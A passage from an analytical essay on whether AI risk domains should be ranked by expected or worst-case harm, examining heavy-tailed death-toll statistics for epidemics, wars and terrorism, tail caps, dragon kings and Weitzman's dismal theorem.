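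The boundaries between AI risk domains are partly a matter of convenience. OpenAI, for example, puts biological and chemical threats in one category. When we merge domains, their expected harms add up, but their return levels don't. Ten domains like A, each with an exponent of 0.6 and one event per century, have a 100-year return level of 1,000 deaths apiece. Merged into one domain, they have a 100-year return level of 46,000 deaths.

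A reasonable reply to Evans and Verlander is that people may care more about 1,000 deaths in one accident than about 1,000 separate deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes limit lines that reflect this attitude by requiring an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times rarer. Scoring each event by the square of its death toll builds a similar attitude into the average and makes it much easier for the average to agree with the maximum. Squaring the toll halves the effective exponent, so even a tail with an exponent of 1.4 behaves like one with 0.7. In the worked example at 1.4, B's events would have to be about 2,600 times as frequent as A's for B to overtake A on the average, compared with 1.3 times without squaring. Anyone who gives this much extra weight to large events will seldom need to choose between the two rules. The original frequency condition still applies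 for someone who counts every death equally.

### Why two heavy tails are not enough

The two rules can rank domains differently even when both domains have very heavy tails. Suppose two domains each have a cap of eight billion deaths and an exponent of 0.6, but one has an event per decade and the other an event per century. The first has ten times the expected harm, 144,000 deaths a year against 14,400, but they tie on maximum harm because their caps are equal.

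Lowering the cap of the more frequent domain to four billion deaths turns this tie into a reversal. That domain's expected harm is then 109,000 deaths a year, still more than seven times that of the rarer domain, but ranking by maximum harm puts the rarer domain first. That ranking depends entirely on events that kill more than four billion people, which the rarer domain produces about once in 900,000 years. It is hard to see why anybody should set priorities on this basis. Both domains are pandemic-class, so the two rules can disagree even when both harms are large.

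Different tail exponents can make the two rankings disagree even when event rates are equal. Suppose two domains each have 0.1 events a year. The first has an exponent of 0.6 and a cap of 100 million deaths, and the second has an exponent of 1.4 and a cap of eight billion. The first has the heavier tail, and its expected harm is about 24,900 deaths a year, compared with 350 for the second. It also has the higher 100-year return level, and its yearly chance of an event above one million deaths is about 250 times as high. The second still has the higher maximum, because its events can exceed 100 million deaths, though they do so only once in 100 million years.

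With different exponents, the curves can also cross when the caps are the same. Give both domains a cap of eight billion again, but let the one with the lighter tail have ten events a year and the one with the heavier tail only one per century. The light-tailed domain has more than twice the expected harm, and it is more likely to produce an event above one million deaths. The heavy-tailed domain is more likely to produce one above ten million. The curves cross at about 5.6 million deaths, where

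x = L × (λ_light / λ_heavy)^(1/(α_light − α_heavy))

A worst-case threshold on either side of this point gives a different answer.

Chen and Wang's survey of published exponents suggests that real hazards would often fail the dominance condition. Losses from cyber incidents and from nuclear accidents both have exponents of about 0.6 to 0.7, although the incidents differ greatly in how often they occur and in how much damage they could do. Studies of earthquake losses give anything from 0.6 to 1.5. (Most of these exponents are for money, not deaths.)

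The cyber exponents are also hard to reconcile with Anterola and colleagues' estimate. If cyber losses follow a power law with an exponent of 0.6 or 0.7 up to a cap far above a billion dollars, the largest incidents should account for most of the expected loss, and phishing and ordinary malware for little. So either the cap on a cyber incident is fairly low, or the split assumed in the estimate gives too little weight to rare, very large incidents. The answer could change a ranking, and an exponent alone can't determine it.

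Anterola and colleagues give no figures for the number of biological misuse attempts per year or the harm per successful attempt, because they judge the evidence too thin. Without those figures, nobody can check whether the frequency condition holds when comparing biological misuse with cyberattacks.

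## How heavy are the tails in the records of deaths?

The exponent α strongly affects how much more often a less deadly domain must cause disasters to overtake a deadlier one. There is no long record of mass deaths caused by AI from which to estimate α, so we use exponents from older hazards such as epidemics, wars and terrorist attacks. The records of these hazards differ greatly in size and quality, and the one most relevant to pandemic-class domains is the smallest.

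### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb's study of epidemics covers 72 events, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19, each estimated to have killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of all the deaths in the record. With the Plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS, the share rises to 82%.

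The total death toll is about 2.6 times the largest single toll. Cirillo and Taleb estimate a power-law exponent of 0.62, and by Bingham and Teugels's theorem, a power law with that exponent would also give a ratio of 2.6 on average. Such a close match should not be expected from 72 events, because the ratio varies a lot from one record to another.

Cirillo and Taleb finished the paper in April 2020 and recorded COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, below the 200,000 at which their tail begins. The death toll passed a million later that year.

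### The shadow mean

To reconcile an exponent below 1 with a cap at the world's population, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale of deaths. If y is an epidemic's toll, L the minimum size and H the world's population (7.7 billion), they replace y with

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

The stretching hardly changes any toll in the record. The Black Death, for example, goes from 137.5 million deaths to about 138.7 million. But a toll of half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, a toll of 99% becomes 35 billion, and a toll of 100% becomes infinite. Since the stretched toll has no upper limit, it is valid to model it with an unbounded heavy tail.

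They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard curve for values above a high threshold u:

P(Z > z, given Z > u) = (1 + ξ(z − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ (xi) determines how heavy the tail is. For large z the curve becomes a power law with α = 1/ξ, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. With a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which leaves 25 epidemics, the fit gives a ξ of 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so α is about 0.62.

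The last step is to undo the stretching and compute the mean of the bounded quantity. Cirillo and Taleb call this the shadow mean, since it allows for events larger than any in the record. They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths per epidemic above the threshold, compared with an observed average of 13.9 million for the 25 such epidemics in the record. When epidemics below the threshold are included, using the shadow mean raises the overall mean from 4.9 million to 7 million.

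These figures are not quite consistent. With the published ξ and β, the same formula gives a mean of about 57 million above the threshold, and rounding in those parameters can't explain so large a gap from 20 million. The formula gives 20 million only with the smaller scale parameter that Cirillo and Taleb derive for extending the curve to all 72 epidemics. If that parameter was used, 20 million would be the mean for the whole record, and 7 million would be too low by a factor of almost three.

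Because ancient death tolls are unreliable, Cirillo and Taleb tested their estimate in two ways. They first made 10,000 copies of the data, varying each toll by up to 20% in either direction. The fitted ξ was above 1 in every copy, with a standard deviation of 0.10. They then made another 10,000 copies, each with between one and seven epidemics removed at random, and again found a very heavy tail.

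Neither test is very demanding. Their table gives a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the Spanish flu, which is about 70% either side of the central figure, though they report that their findings hold if they use all the low estimates or all the high ones. Dropping a few epidemics at random will usually remove only one or two of the 25 in the tail. More importantly, both tests measure the effect of errors in the recorded tolls. The standard error of 0.52, which is five times as large, measures how much ξ would vary if history had produced a different set of epidemics. They acknowledge in a footnote that more data from the upper tail could make the mean finite.

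### Does a lognormal fit as well?

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and expanded an objection from his *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*. He argues that the data, though compatible with a power law, are equally compatible with a lognormal, whose mean is finite without any cap.

Cirillo and Taleb check whether the record looks like one a power law would produce, while Corral checks whether a lognormal would produce one that looks any different. He fitted a lognormal to all 72 epidemics, drew artificial records of 72 events from it, and ran the same checks on the real and artificial records. He couldn't tell them apart on the maximum-to-sum ratio or any other measure he tried.

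One of these measures was the mean excess, the average amount by which events above a threshold exceed it. Cirillo and Taleb had plotted it and taken its steady rise as a sign of a heavy tail. Corral points out that when α is below 1 the true mean excess is infinite, so a plot can't estimate it. This seems right, and it removes one of Cirillo and Taleb's supporting arguments.

He also compared the two curves directly. A power law is a limiting case of a lognormal cut off from below, so the lognormal can never fit worse, and the test is whether it fits better by more than its extra parameter would lead one to expect. For the 21 largest epidemics, those above roughly 360,000 deaths, it doesn't, so a power law is enough. When smaller epidemics are included, the lognormal fits significantly better. Even if only the largest events matter for the tail, the result for the top 21 doesn't rule out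 a lognormal, because a power law is also enough, on average, for the 23 largest events in Corral's artificial lognormal records.

The exponent depends on the minimum death toll used in the fit. A plain power law fitted to the 43 epidemics above 33,000 deaths has an α of 0.34. Raising the minimum to 360,000 increases α to 0.45, and at the highest minimums α exceeds 1. A lognormal would produce this drift, because it gets steadily steeper on logarithmic axes.

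The drift is weaker evidence against Cirillo and Taleb than it looks, because their generalized Pareto curve also steepens at first. With their parameters, its local exponent is 0.17 at 200,000 deaths, 0.40 at a million and 0.59 at ten million, and it levels off at 0.62. This steepening explains why they and Corral get such different exponents from the same data. The two accounts differ only at higher death tolls, where the lognormal keeps steepening. On the tolls in Cirillo and Taleb's table, the fitted exponent exceeds 1 only when five or fewer epidemics remain above the cutoff.

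Corral also objects that the Hill estimator, a common way to estimate ξ, assumes a power law and can never return zero or a negative number, so a positive result from it is no evidence that ξ is positive. This objection applies to only part of the evidence, because the estimate of 1.62 comes from a method that allows zero and negative values, and it lies three standard errors above zero. Even that estimate doesn't settle the matter, because a wide lognormal can imitate a power law well enough in a small sample to give a clearly positive ξ.

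Corral himself offers some theoretical support for the power law. In the simplest model of an epidemic, each infected person infects R others on average and a fixed share of the infected die. If R is below 1, outbreaks fade and large tolls are exponentially rare. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by luck or grows without limit. The tolls follow a power law only when R is exactly 1, with an α of one half. People's responses could hold R near 1, because a large epidemic leads them to take measures that lower R, and they tend to relax when it falls. Corral considers a power law reasonable on these grounds, though he calls the model highly idealized and notes that heavy-tailed superspreading would raise α above one half.

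He is more worried that the record is incomplete. It contains a single epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, and 11 since 2008. He lists ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that are missing from it. Dropping events at random can't correct for this, because chroniclers and historians are more likely to miss a medium-sized epidemic than an enormous one. If medium-sized epidemics within the tail are missing, the fitted α is too low and the tail looks heavier than it is.

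The risk still looks large under a lognormal. The 18 past epidemics that killed at least a million people killed 21 million on average. Corral's fitted lognormal gives an average of 109 million for epidemics of that size, which he finds exaggerated. A power law with α below 1 and no cap gives an infinite average.

### The end of the curve

The shadow mean depends on an assumption about the curve near H. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, shows how much by changing only the way the curve ends, while keeping α at 0.62 above 200,000 deaths and the population at eight billion.

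| How the curve ends | Mean deaths per epidemic above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Exponential decline with a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Exponential decline with a scale of 8 billion | 16.3 million |
| Power law up to 8 billion, larger outcomes discarded | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale | 26.5 million |
| Power law up to 8 billion, larger outcomes counted as 8 billion | 29.9 million |
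| Observed average | 14.0 million |

Corral shows that Cirillo and Taleb's method takes nearly all the probability that an unbounded power law puts above eight billion deaths and piles it up just below eight billion, on epidemics that kill almost everybody. They describe the method as a smooth way of respecting the bound, but this is closer to the opposite. We did the same thing more crudely in the earlier tables, where we counted any outcome above the cap as equal to the cap. In the 29.9 million row, one epidemic in about 700 kills the entire population, and that outcome supplies more than a third of the mean. Corral sees no physical reason to give it so much weight.

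We can't tell from the record which ending is right, because the curves that run up to eight billion deaths are almost identical below one billion, and the chance that even one of 72 epidemics would pass one billion is about 1%. A single figure for the shadow mean depends mostly on the model that produced it, but a range from 2.7 million to 30 million still helps someone compare domains when the other domain's average is in the thousands. For that purpose, Corral goes too far in concluding that calculating such means is pointless and that risk assessors should use other measures.

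### Average deaths per year

Estimating expected harm also requires an event rate, and gaps in the record matter even more here. Dividing the deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's table by the number of years it covers gives the simplest estimates of the yearly average. The table also scales each toll up to the population of 2020. Corral identifies 1485 to 2000 as the most evenly recorded period, with 50 epidemics, or about one per decade.

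| Period | Deaths per year, as recorded | Deaths per year, scaled to the population of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 429 BC to 2020 | 140,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1485 to 2000 | 270,000 | 1.5 million |

The highest figure is about 18 times the lowest, even without extrapolating the tail. Four-fifths of the 2.5 million come from two events, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, each equivalent to more than two billion deaths after scaling.

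Corral doubts that death tolls should be scaled by world population. He asks why the plague of Athens should scale with the population of the world rather than that of Greece, and why deaths should rise in strict proportion to population at all. He adds that medieval epidemics spread differently from modern ones and met much weaker countermeasures. These are good reasons to distrust the scaled figures in the right-hand column. But the unscaled figures in the left-hand column ignore population growth, and an epidemic that struck a world of 200 million people could have killed more in a world of eight billion.

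Using the shadow mean changes the estimate less than these choices do. With 72 epidemics in 2,448 years, an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic gives about 210,000 deaths a year, and an average of 20 million gives about 590,000.

### Wars

The record of wars is much larger. Cirillo and Taleb's war study covers 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and includes mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Their power-law tail begins at 25,000 casualties and contains 331 conflicts. The fitted ξ is 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12, so α is about 0.67. When they scale the tolls to the population of 2015 and stretch them as above, ξ is 1.59 and α is 0.63.

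The estimate lies four standard errors on the heavy side of 1, compared with 1.2 standard errors for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb also drew 100,000 random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and ξ was 1 or below in fewer than 0.5% of them. When the record is restricted to the years since 1500, α is still below 1, at about 0.7.

Their shadow mean for large wars, at the 2015 population, is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. When they raised the cap by a quarter, from a world population of 7.2 billion to nine billion, the mean rose by about a tenth, roughly as expected from the factor H^(1−α).

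Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found similar exponents in three modern databases in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016). Their density exponents convert to tail exponents of 0.63 for wars from 1816 to 2007, 0.54 for conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and 0.64 for battle deaths from 1989 to 2014. Hanson's older figure of 0.41 is lower than all three.

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's other results show that a minor hazard can have a very heavy tail, at least over the range that the data cover. Miscellaneous accidents have an α of 0.81, also below 1, but the 1,062 such accidents in their database killed 62,822 people between 1900 and 2013, or about 550 a year.

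One weakness of the war estimates is that they depend on what researchers count as one war. Cirillo and Taleb admit that "Mongolian Invasions" is a label historians put on many separate campaigns. Researchers could split long wars into 25-year pieces, but Cirillo and Taleb ask why the pieces should last 25 years rather than 17.

Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, show that this choice can greatly change the exponent. After conversion, α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for the death tolls of entire wars, but about 1.5 for those of single attacks and clashes within a war. To see whether the two findings are compatible, they simulated 1,000 wars, drawing each war's exponent from a normal distribution centred on 1.5 and its number of clashes from a lognormal distribution. They added up the deaths in each war, took samples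 of 100 wars, and fitted a power law to the totals in each sample. The fitted exponents clustered between 0.5 and 0.7, as in the historical data.

Their explanation is that a few simulated wars combine a high proportion of large clashes with a very large number of clashes, and these wars make the tail of the totals heavier. The simulation shows that both findings can be true, but it is weaker evidence that adding up clashes causes the heavy tail. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about one simulated war in six has an exponent below 1, so some of the tails were very heavy before any clashes were added up.

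Expected harm is the same whether we count a war as one event or as a thousand clashes, because the number of people who die each year doesn't change. The exponent α, the event rate and the worst case do change, so comparing α across domains only makes sense if the events are of a similar kind.

### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism databases define an event very narrowly. In the one Clauset and colleagues used, an event is an attack on a single target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as three. Of the 9,101 attacks since 1968 that killed anybody, 547 killed at least 12 people and belong to the tail. Clauset and colleagues estimate an α of 1.38 with a standard error of 0.06, which is more than six standard errors above 1.

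The contrast with epidemics also appears in the raw data. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people by the database's count, far more than any other attack but only about 7% of all deaths in the record. An uncapped power law with this exponent and a minimum of 12 deaths has a mean of about 44 deaths.

Clauset and colleagues tested a lognormal and rejected it. Six years later, *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) used a larger version of the database, with 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007, and found almost the same α, 1.4. But a direct comparison of the curves over the tail could not rule out a lognormal or a stretched exponential (a curve that eventually falls faster than any power law), so the shape of the tail is uncertain even with thousands of attacks.

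They then measured how much the choice of curve matters. They removed the New York attack from the data, refitted each curve to thousands of random resamplings, and estimated the probability of at least one attack of that size between 1968 and 2007. The lognormal gave 11%, the stretched exponential 19%, and the power law 30% or 35%, depending on whether they fixed the start of the tail in advance. The highest estimate is about three times the lowest, which is modest compared with the disagreement about epidemics. One reason is that the New York attack was nearly six times as large as the next largest in the data, so the curves don't have to be extrapolated very far.

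The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended more on the number of attacks. The power law gave a 12% chance of another attack of that size if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% if there were 2,000 and 94% if there were 10,000. When the tail is fairly thin, preventing ordinary attacks is also an effective way to reduce the chance of an extraordinary one.

International attacks, in which the attackers and the target come from different countries, have a heavier tail than terrorism as a whole. They make up 12% of the database and have an α of 0.93, compared with 1.4 for all attacks. In a mixture of two power laws, the heavier one dominates at large enough sizes, however rare its events. If the exponent of 0.93 continued to hold for very large attacks, the curve for all terrorism would flatten, and 1.4 would understate the risk of the largest attacks.

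Clauset and Woodard's own results hint at this. They put the chance of a New York-sized attack at 48% for international attacks and 30% to 35% for all attacks, but the first figure can't be higher than the second, because international attacks are a subset of all attacks. The confidence intervals overlap, so the discrepancy may be noise. The exponent for international attacks was also fitted to data starting at one death, so the many small attacks strongly influence it, and it may not describe the tail well.

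### Which side of 1?

The ranges in this table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published errors, and they are valid only if the fitted curve has the right shape.

| Domain | Events (in the tail, where reported) | α | Approximate 95% range | Rival distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, generalized Pareto fit | 72 (25) | 0.62 | 0.38 to 1.67 | Lognormal fits as well |
| Epidemics, plain power law | 72 (43) | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.45 | Lognormal fits better |
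| Wars, AD 1 to 2015 | 565 (331) | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.80 | None compared |
| Wars, 1816 to 2007 | 662 | 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.69 | None compared |
| Conflicts, 1946 to 2008 | 1,957 | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.66 | None compared |
| Battle deaths, 1989 to 2014 | 1,306 | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.78 | None compared |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968 to 2006 | 9,101 (547) | 1.38 | 1.26 to 1.50 | Lognormal rejected |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968 to 2007 | 13,274 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Lognormal and stretched exponential not ruled out |
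| International terrorist attacks, 1968 to 2007 | about 1,600 | 0.93 | 0.85 to 1.01 | None compared |

Wars fall below 1 on every estimate, provided that we count whole wars and accept a power law, which no study in the table compared with another distribution. Terrorist attacks as a whole fall above 1, and international attacks are too close to 1 to classify. Epidemics can't be classified either, because the best single estimate is below 1 but the interval around it extends well above 1. Nearly everyone who uses the argument assumes that epidemics fall below 1.

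The narrow interval for the plain power law understates the uncertainty in the exponent, α. The standard error of such a fit is about α/√n, where n is the number of events in the tail, so when α is small, the error is small even with only 43 events. This error doesn't include how much the fitted exponent changes as the starting point of the tail moves, and that change is far larger.

The generalized Pareto fit allows for some of that drift because it estimates a scale as well as an exponent, but this also makes the error larger. In large samples the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. For 25 epidemics that is 2.62/5, or 0.52, the figure that Cirillo and Taleb report. With the same ξ, it would take about 70 epidemics above 200,000 deaths for the whole 95% interval to lie above 1. The record from 1485 to 2000 contains one roughly every 29 years, so at that rate another 45 or so would take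 more than a thousand years. If the true α were 0.8, it would take over 300 such epidemics to exclude 1.

The uncertainty about α greatly affects a ranking. In the earlier example, the two domains had the same exponent and minimum size, but one had a cap of eight billion deaths and the other a cap of 20,000. At an α of 0.38, the domain with the lower cap would need to have events about 3,200 times as often as the other to have the higher expected harm. At an α of 1.67, it would need to have them only 1.1 times as often.

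## What happens to the rankings if the tail is cut off?

Even if we knew the exact exponent for epidemics, the average would still depend on how the power law ends. It can end in several ways, which have different effects on the average and the maximum.

### How a tail can end

The simplest way for the tail to end is at a hard limit, like the caps in the earlier examples. That limit may be far below the world's population. For example, a pathogen that infected four-fifths of humanity and killed one in 64 of those infected would kill 100 million people. If no pathogen could do worse, the cap would be 100 million deaths. A hard limit sets the maximum directly and, when α is well below 1, also strongly affects the mean.

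A tail can also bend. As an epidemic grows, survivors become immune, people avoid each other, and health authorities vaccinate or close schools. Very large tolls then become rarer than the power law implies, though no particular toll becomes impossible. One way to model this is to multiply the power law by an exponential factor:

P(X > x) = (x/L)^(−α) × e^(−(x−L)/S)

S is the size at which the bend starts to matter. With an exponent of 0.6, a minimum L of 1,000 deaths and an S of 100 million, the mean is about 220,000 deaths per event, 85% lower than the 1,441,000 for a hard limit at eight billion. The chance that an event kills more than a billion people falls from about one in 4,000 to one in 88 million. But the maximum is still eight billion, because the formula gives every toll some probability.

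Public health measures may not bend the tail. They could instead produce a power law if, as Corral suggested, they hold R (new infections per case) close to 1. In the simplest version of his model, though, R would have to be extremely close to 1. If R is slightly below 1 from the first case, the exponential decline sets in at roughly 2/(1 − R)² infections, which is 20,000 at an R of 0.99 and two million at 0.999. Early control that kept R slightly below 1 would therefore bend the tail far below the size of a pandemic. But if control begins only after millions have been infected, many more people will die before the epidemic fades.

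The third possibility is that the tail does not follow a power law. A lognormal has a finite mean, but that mean can still depend heavily on the cap. With Corral's fitted parameters, the uncapped mean is about 26 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of it comes from epidemics that kill over eight billion people. Capping the toll at eight billion reduces the mean to about 14 million, and capping it at 100 million reduces it to about four million.

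Giving up the power law needn't lower the rank of epidemics either. The fitted lognormal puts about 21% of epidemics above a million deaths, close to the 25% in the record, whereas a plain power law with an exponent of 0.6 and a minimum of 1,000 deaths puts fewer than 2% there. Corral adds that other curves, such as the stretched exponential, could probably fit as well, and that statistics alone can't identify the true one. He grants that a risk manager might choose the power law as the more conservative option, because it gives the most extreme events a higher probability. That makes sense for a single hazard, but overstating the harm in one domain of a ranking pushes another domain down the list, so neither overstating nor understating harm is conservative for the ranking as a whole.

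### How far the cap moves the ranking

In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.6, domain A had a cap of eight billion deaths and domain B had a cap of 20,000. This table changes only how A's tail ends.

| How A's tail ends | Mean deaths per event, A | Maximum, A | How many times as frequent B's events must be to overtake A on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at 8 billion | 1,441,000 | 8 billion | 212 |
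| Hard limit at 1 billion | 626,000 | 1 billion | 92 |
| Hard limit at 100 million | 248,500 | 100 million | 37 |
| Hard limit at 10 million | 98,000 | 10 million | 14 |
| Gradual bend, S = 100 million | 220,000 | 8 billion | 32 |

A ranks first on maximum harm in every row. The ranking on expected harm depends on the event rates. If A has one event per century, B overtakes it at about two events a year when A's cap is eight billion, but at only one every seven years when the cap is 10 million. If B's events are more than 212 times as frequent as A's, B leads whatever A's cap is. If they are less than 14 times as frequent, A leads at any cap of 10 million or more. Between those ratios, the order depends on the cap.

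Past events put only a lower bound on the cap, which must be at least as large as the largest event. The Black Death killed an estimated 137.5 million people, so anyone who caps natural epidemics at 100 million has to argue that modern medicine and sanitation have lowered the cap, which may be true. No recorded epidemic came near the higher caps in the table, but that doesn't show that those caps are too high.

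The cap matters less when the tail is lighter. At an exponent of 0.8, the multiples for caps of eight billion, 100 million and 10 million are 23, 9 and 5. At an exponent of 1.4, the multiple is about 1.3 for all three caps. So the ranking is most sensitive to the cap when the exponent is well below 1, which is also when the argument that the two rules agree looks strongest.

A return level for an ordinary period avoids this problem. With one event per century, even a cap of 10 million would not change A's return level for periods shorter than about 25,000 years.

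In data on wars, the estimated risk of extinction depends heavily on how the tail is assumed to end. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of the years from 1400 to 2000, measured by conflict deaths as a share of the world's population. A generalized Pareto curve gives a 0.035% chance per year that conflict kills everyone, while an ordinary Pareto curve (a power law) gives effectively zero. With eight billion people alive, 0.035% is 2.8 million expected deaths a year from extinction alone. The 95th percentile across the distributions is 5% a year, which the post rejects because humanity would then have had almost no chance of surviving the last six centuries. Even after corrections for missing deaths, conflict killed only about 1% of the world's population in the worst year in the data, so all these estimates extrapolate by a factor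 of about 100.

The post gives more weight to power laws fitted to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years. The curve steepens sharply above about 0.1% of the population, so the estimated chance of extinction falls from roughly 0.001% a year to one in 110 billion when only the worst 32 years remain. The post treats 32 years as a sufficient sample, which seems too generous. The worst years cluster in the first half of the seventeenth century, many of them during the Thirty Years' War, and 32 years from a few long wars provide much less information than 32 separate wars.

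### When the largest events are more common than expected

The changes so far all make the largest events rarer than the power law implies, but such events could also be more common. Researchers call an event a "dragon king" if it is far larger than we would expect from the power law that fits the smaller ones. It usually comes from a different mechanism that leaves no trace among the smaller events.

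Vasco Grilo, who wrote the post on conflicts, and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum while discussing whether saving a life in a catastrophe is worth more than saving one in normal times. Grilo had assumed that the ratio of the population before a catastrophe to the population after it follows a power law. Cotton-Barratt objected that Grilo's conclusion depended heavily on this assumption, which makes very large events rare and all but rules out extinction, because extinction would require an infinite ratio. He added that the largest events are often bigger than a power law predicts.

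Grilo replied that a much flatter curve would also be implausible. If the ratio were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a loss of between 99.99% and 99.999% of humanity would be as likely as a loss of between 90% and 99%. He also pointed out that tails can steepen as well as flatten. In his data on annual war deaths, the curve flattens between 0.01% and 0.1% of the world's population, as it would with a dragon king, and then falls faster than a power law. Since either could happen beyond the data, he considered a power law a decent assumption. He thought that supposing the tail flattens enough for the biggest catastrophes to dominate would assume the conclusion.

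Cotton-Barratt didn't think Grilo's tiny extinction probabilities were crazy for the current state of the world. But he was concerned that nearly all the risk comes from some powerful new technology, which could produce very large events by a mechanism that past wars didn't have.

Grilo is right that the possibility of dragon kings doesn't establish that they dominate. But if the power law is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the frequency of the largest events by the same factor, this uncertainty raises expected harm. For example, if those events are equally likely to be ten times rarer or ten times more common than the power law implies, they are on average about five times as common.

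A dragon king can also make the fitted exponent nearly irrelevant. With an exponent of 1.4, a minimum of 1,000 deaths and any high cap, the mean is about 3,500 deaths per event. A separate mechanism that gives each event a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people would add 100,000 deaths to the mean, nearly thirty times the original figure. At one event a year, this mechanism would operate about once in 10,000 years, so a century of data would almost certainly contain no sign of it. An AI system that enabled a new kind of attack would be such a mechanism, and exponents fitted to older attacks would be a poor guide to the worst results of the new ones.

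### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) proved his "dismal theorem" about expected losses that depend on an unobserved extreme.

Weitzman compares the present with a time about two centuries from now. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with present consumption set at 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little, so he values it at C^(−η), where η (eta) measures aversion to risk and is typically 2. With that value, if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as now, and if it falls to a hundredth, 10,000 times as much. The average of C^(−η) over all possible futures is how much we should give up today to provide one more unit then.

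The proof is easiest to follow when the logarithm of C has a normal distribution. If we know the variance of that distribution, the average is finite. The normal distribution has thin tails, so as outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than their harm grows.

But we have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, so there is always some chance that it is much larger than it looks. Averaging the normal curve over all the spreads that are still possible gives a different curve, Student's t. It looks almost the same in the middle, but its tails follow a power law for any finite number of observations, although they get lighter as the number grows.

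The chance that the logarithm of consumption falls by an amount s now shrinks like a power of s, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e^(ηs). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite however much data we have. Weitzman shows that the result also holds for a wide range of starting distributions besides the normal curve, and for other forms of risk aversion.

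To get a finite answer, he imposes a minimum level of consumption and relates it to what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If η is 2 and the value of a statistical life is 100 times a person's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. Since the disaster could be the end of civilisation, he thinks the right value could be much higher than the usual one for a single life. As this value rises, the minimum approaches zero and the average grows without limit.

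Weitzman anticipated the objection that infinities have no place in a theory of choice. He wrote that truncating the tail removes the infinity but leaves a large number that depends on "obscure bounds, truncations" and similar devices. He thought the only legitimate way around this was to have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. Some domains, arguably including chemical attacks, may have such a physical limit.

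If we count every death equally, harm grows only in proportion to the number of deaths, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But averaging over an unknown parameter has a similar effect. Suppose we think the exponent is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4, with a minimum of 1,000 deaths and a cap of eight billion. Using the middle value, 1, gives a mean of 16,900 deaths per event. Averaging the means for 0.6 and 1.4 gives about 722,000, nearly all of it from 0.6, the exponent with the heavier tail.

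The cap matters even if the heavier tail is unlikely. If we give a 90% probability to an exponent of 1.4 and 10% to an exponent of 0.6, the mean is about 147,000 deaths with a cap of eight billion and 28,000 with a cap of 100 million. The data can't rule out an exponent below 1 for epidemics, so their expected harm depends on the cap.

### Replies to the theorem

The economist Nordhaus (2009) made the first reply in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, separates weak from strong tail dominance, using the example of a rule about how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planning for the hundred-year earthquake might require a distance of 100 metres. Under weak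 dominance, planning for rarer and rarer earthquakes raises the distance by smaller and smaller amounts, so it eventually settles, though the tail may affect it a great deal. Under strong dominance, the distance keeps growing and no best policy exists.

Death tolls can show only weak dominance, because they can't exceed the world's population. The average death toll is therefore always finite, but it may depend heavily on outcomes within a factor of ten of that limit.

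Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. That assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. He thinks the loss should be extremely large but finite. He then argues that warming itself is limited, because ice cores suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by no more than about 12°C. He cites a proof by Costello, Neubert and colleagues that a firm upper limit on warming removes strong dominance.

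Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the first version of this argument. Even if the temperature has a limit, we don't know how much damage temperatures near that limit would do, so the estimate of damage is still uncertain. He noted that Nordhaus's own climate models assume a quadratic formula for damage. Many formulas fit the damage expected from mild warming but give enormously different results for extreme warming. A limit on deaths has the same weakness. People can agree that no pandemic could kill more than eight billion people and still disagree about whether the worst realistic one would kill eight billion or 100 million.

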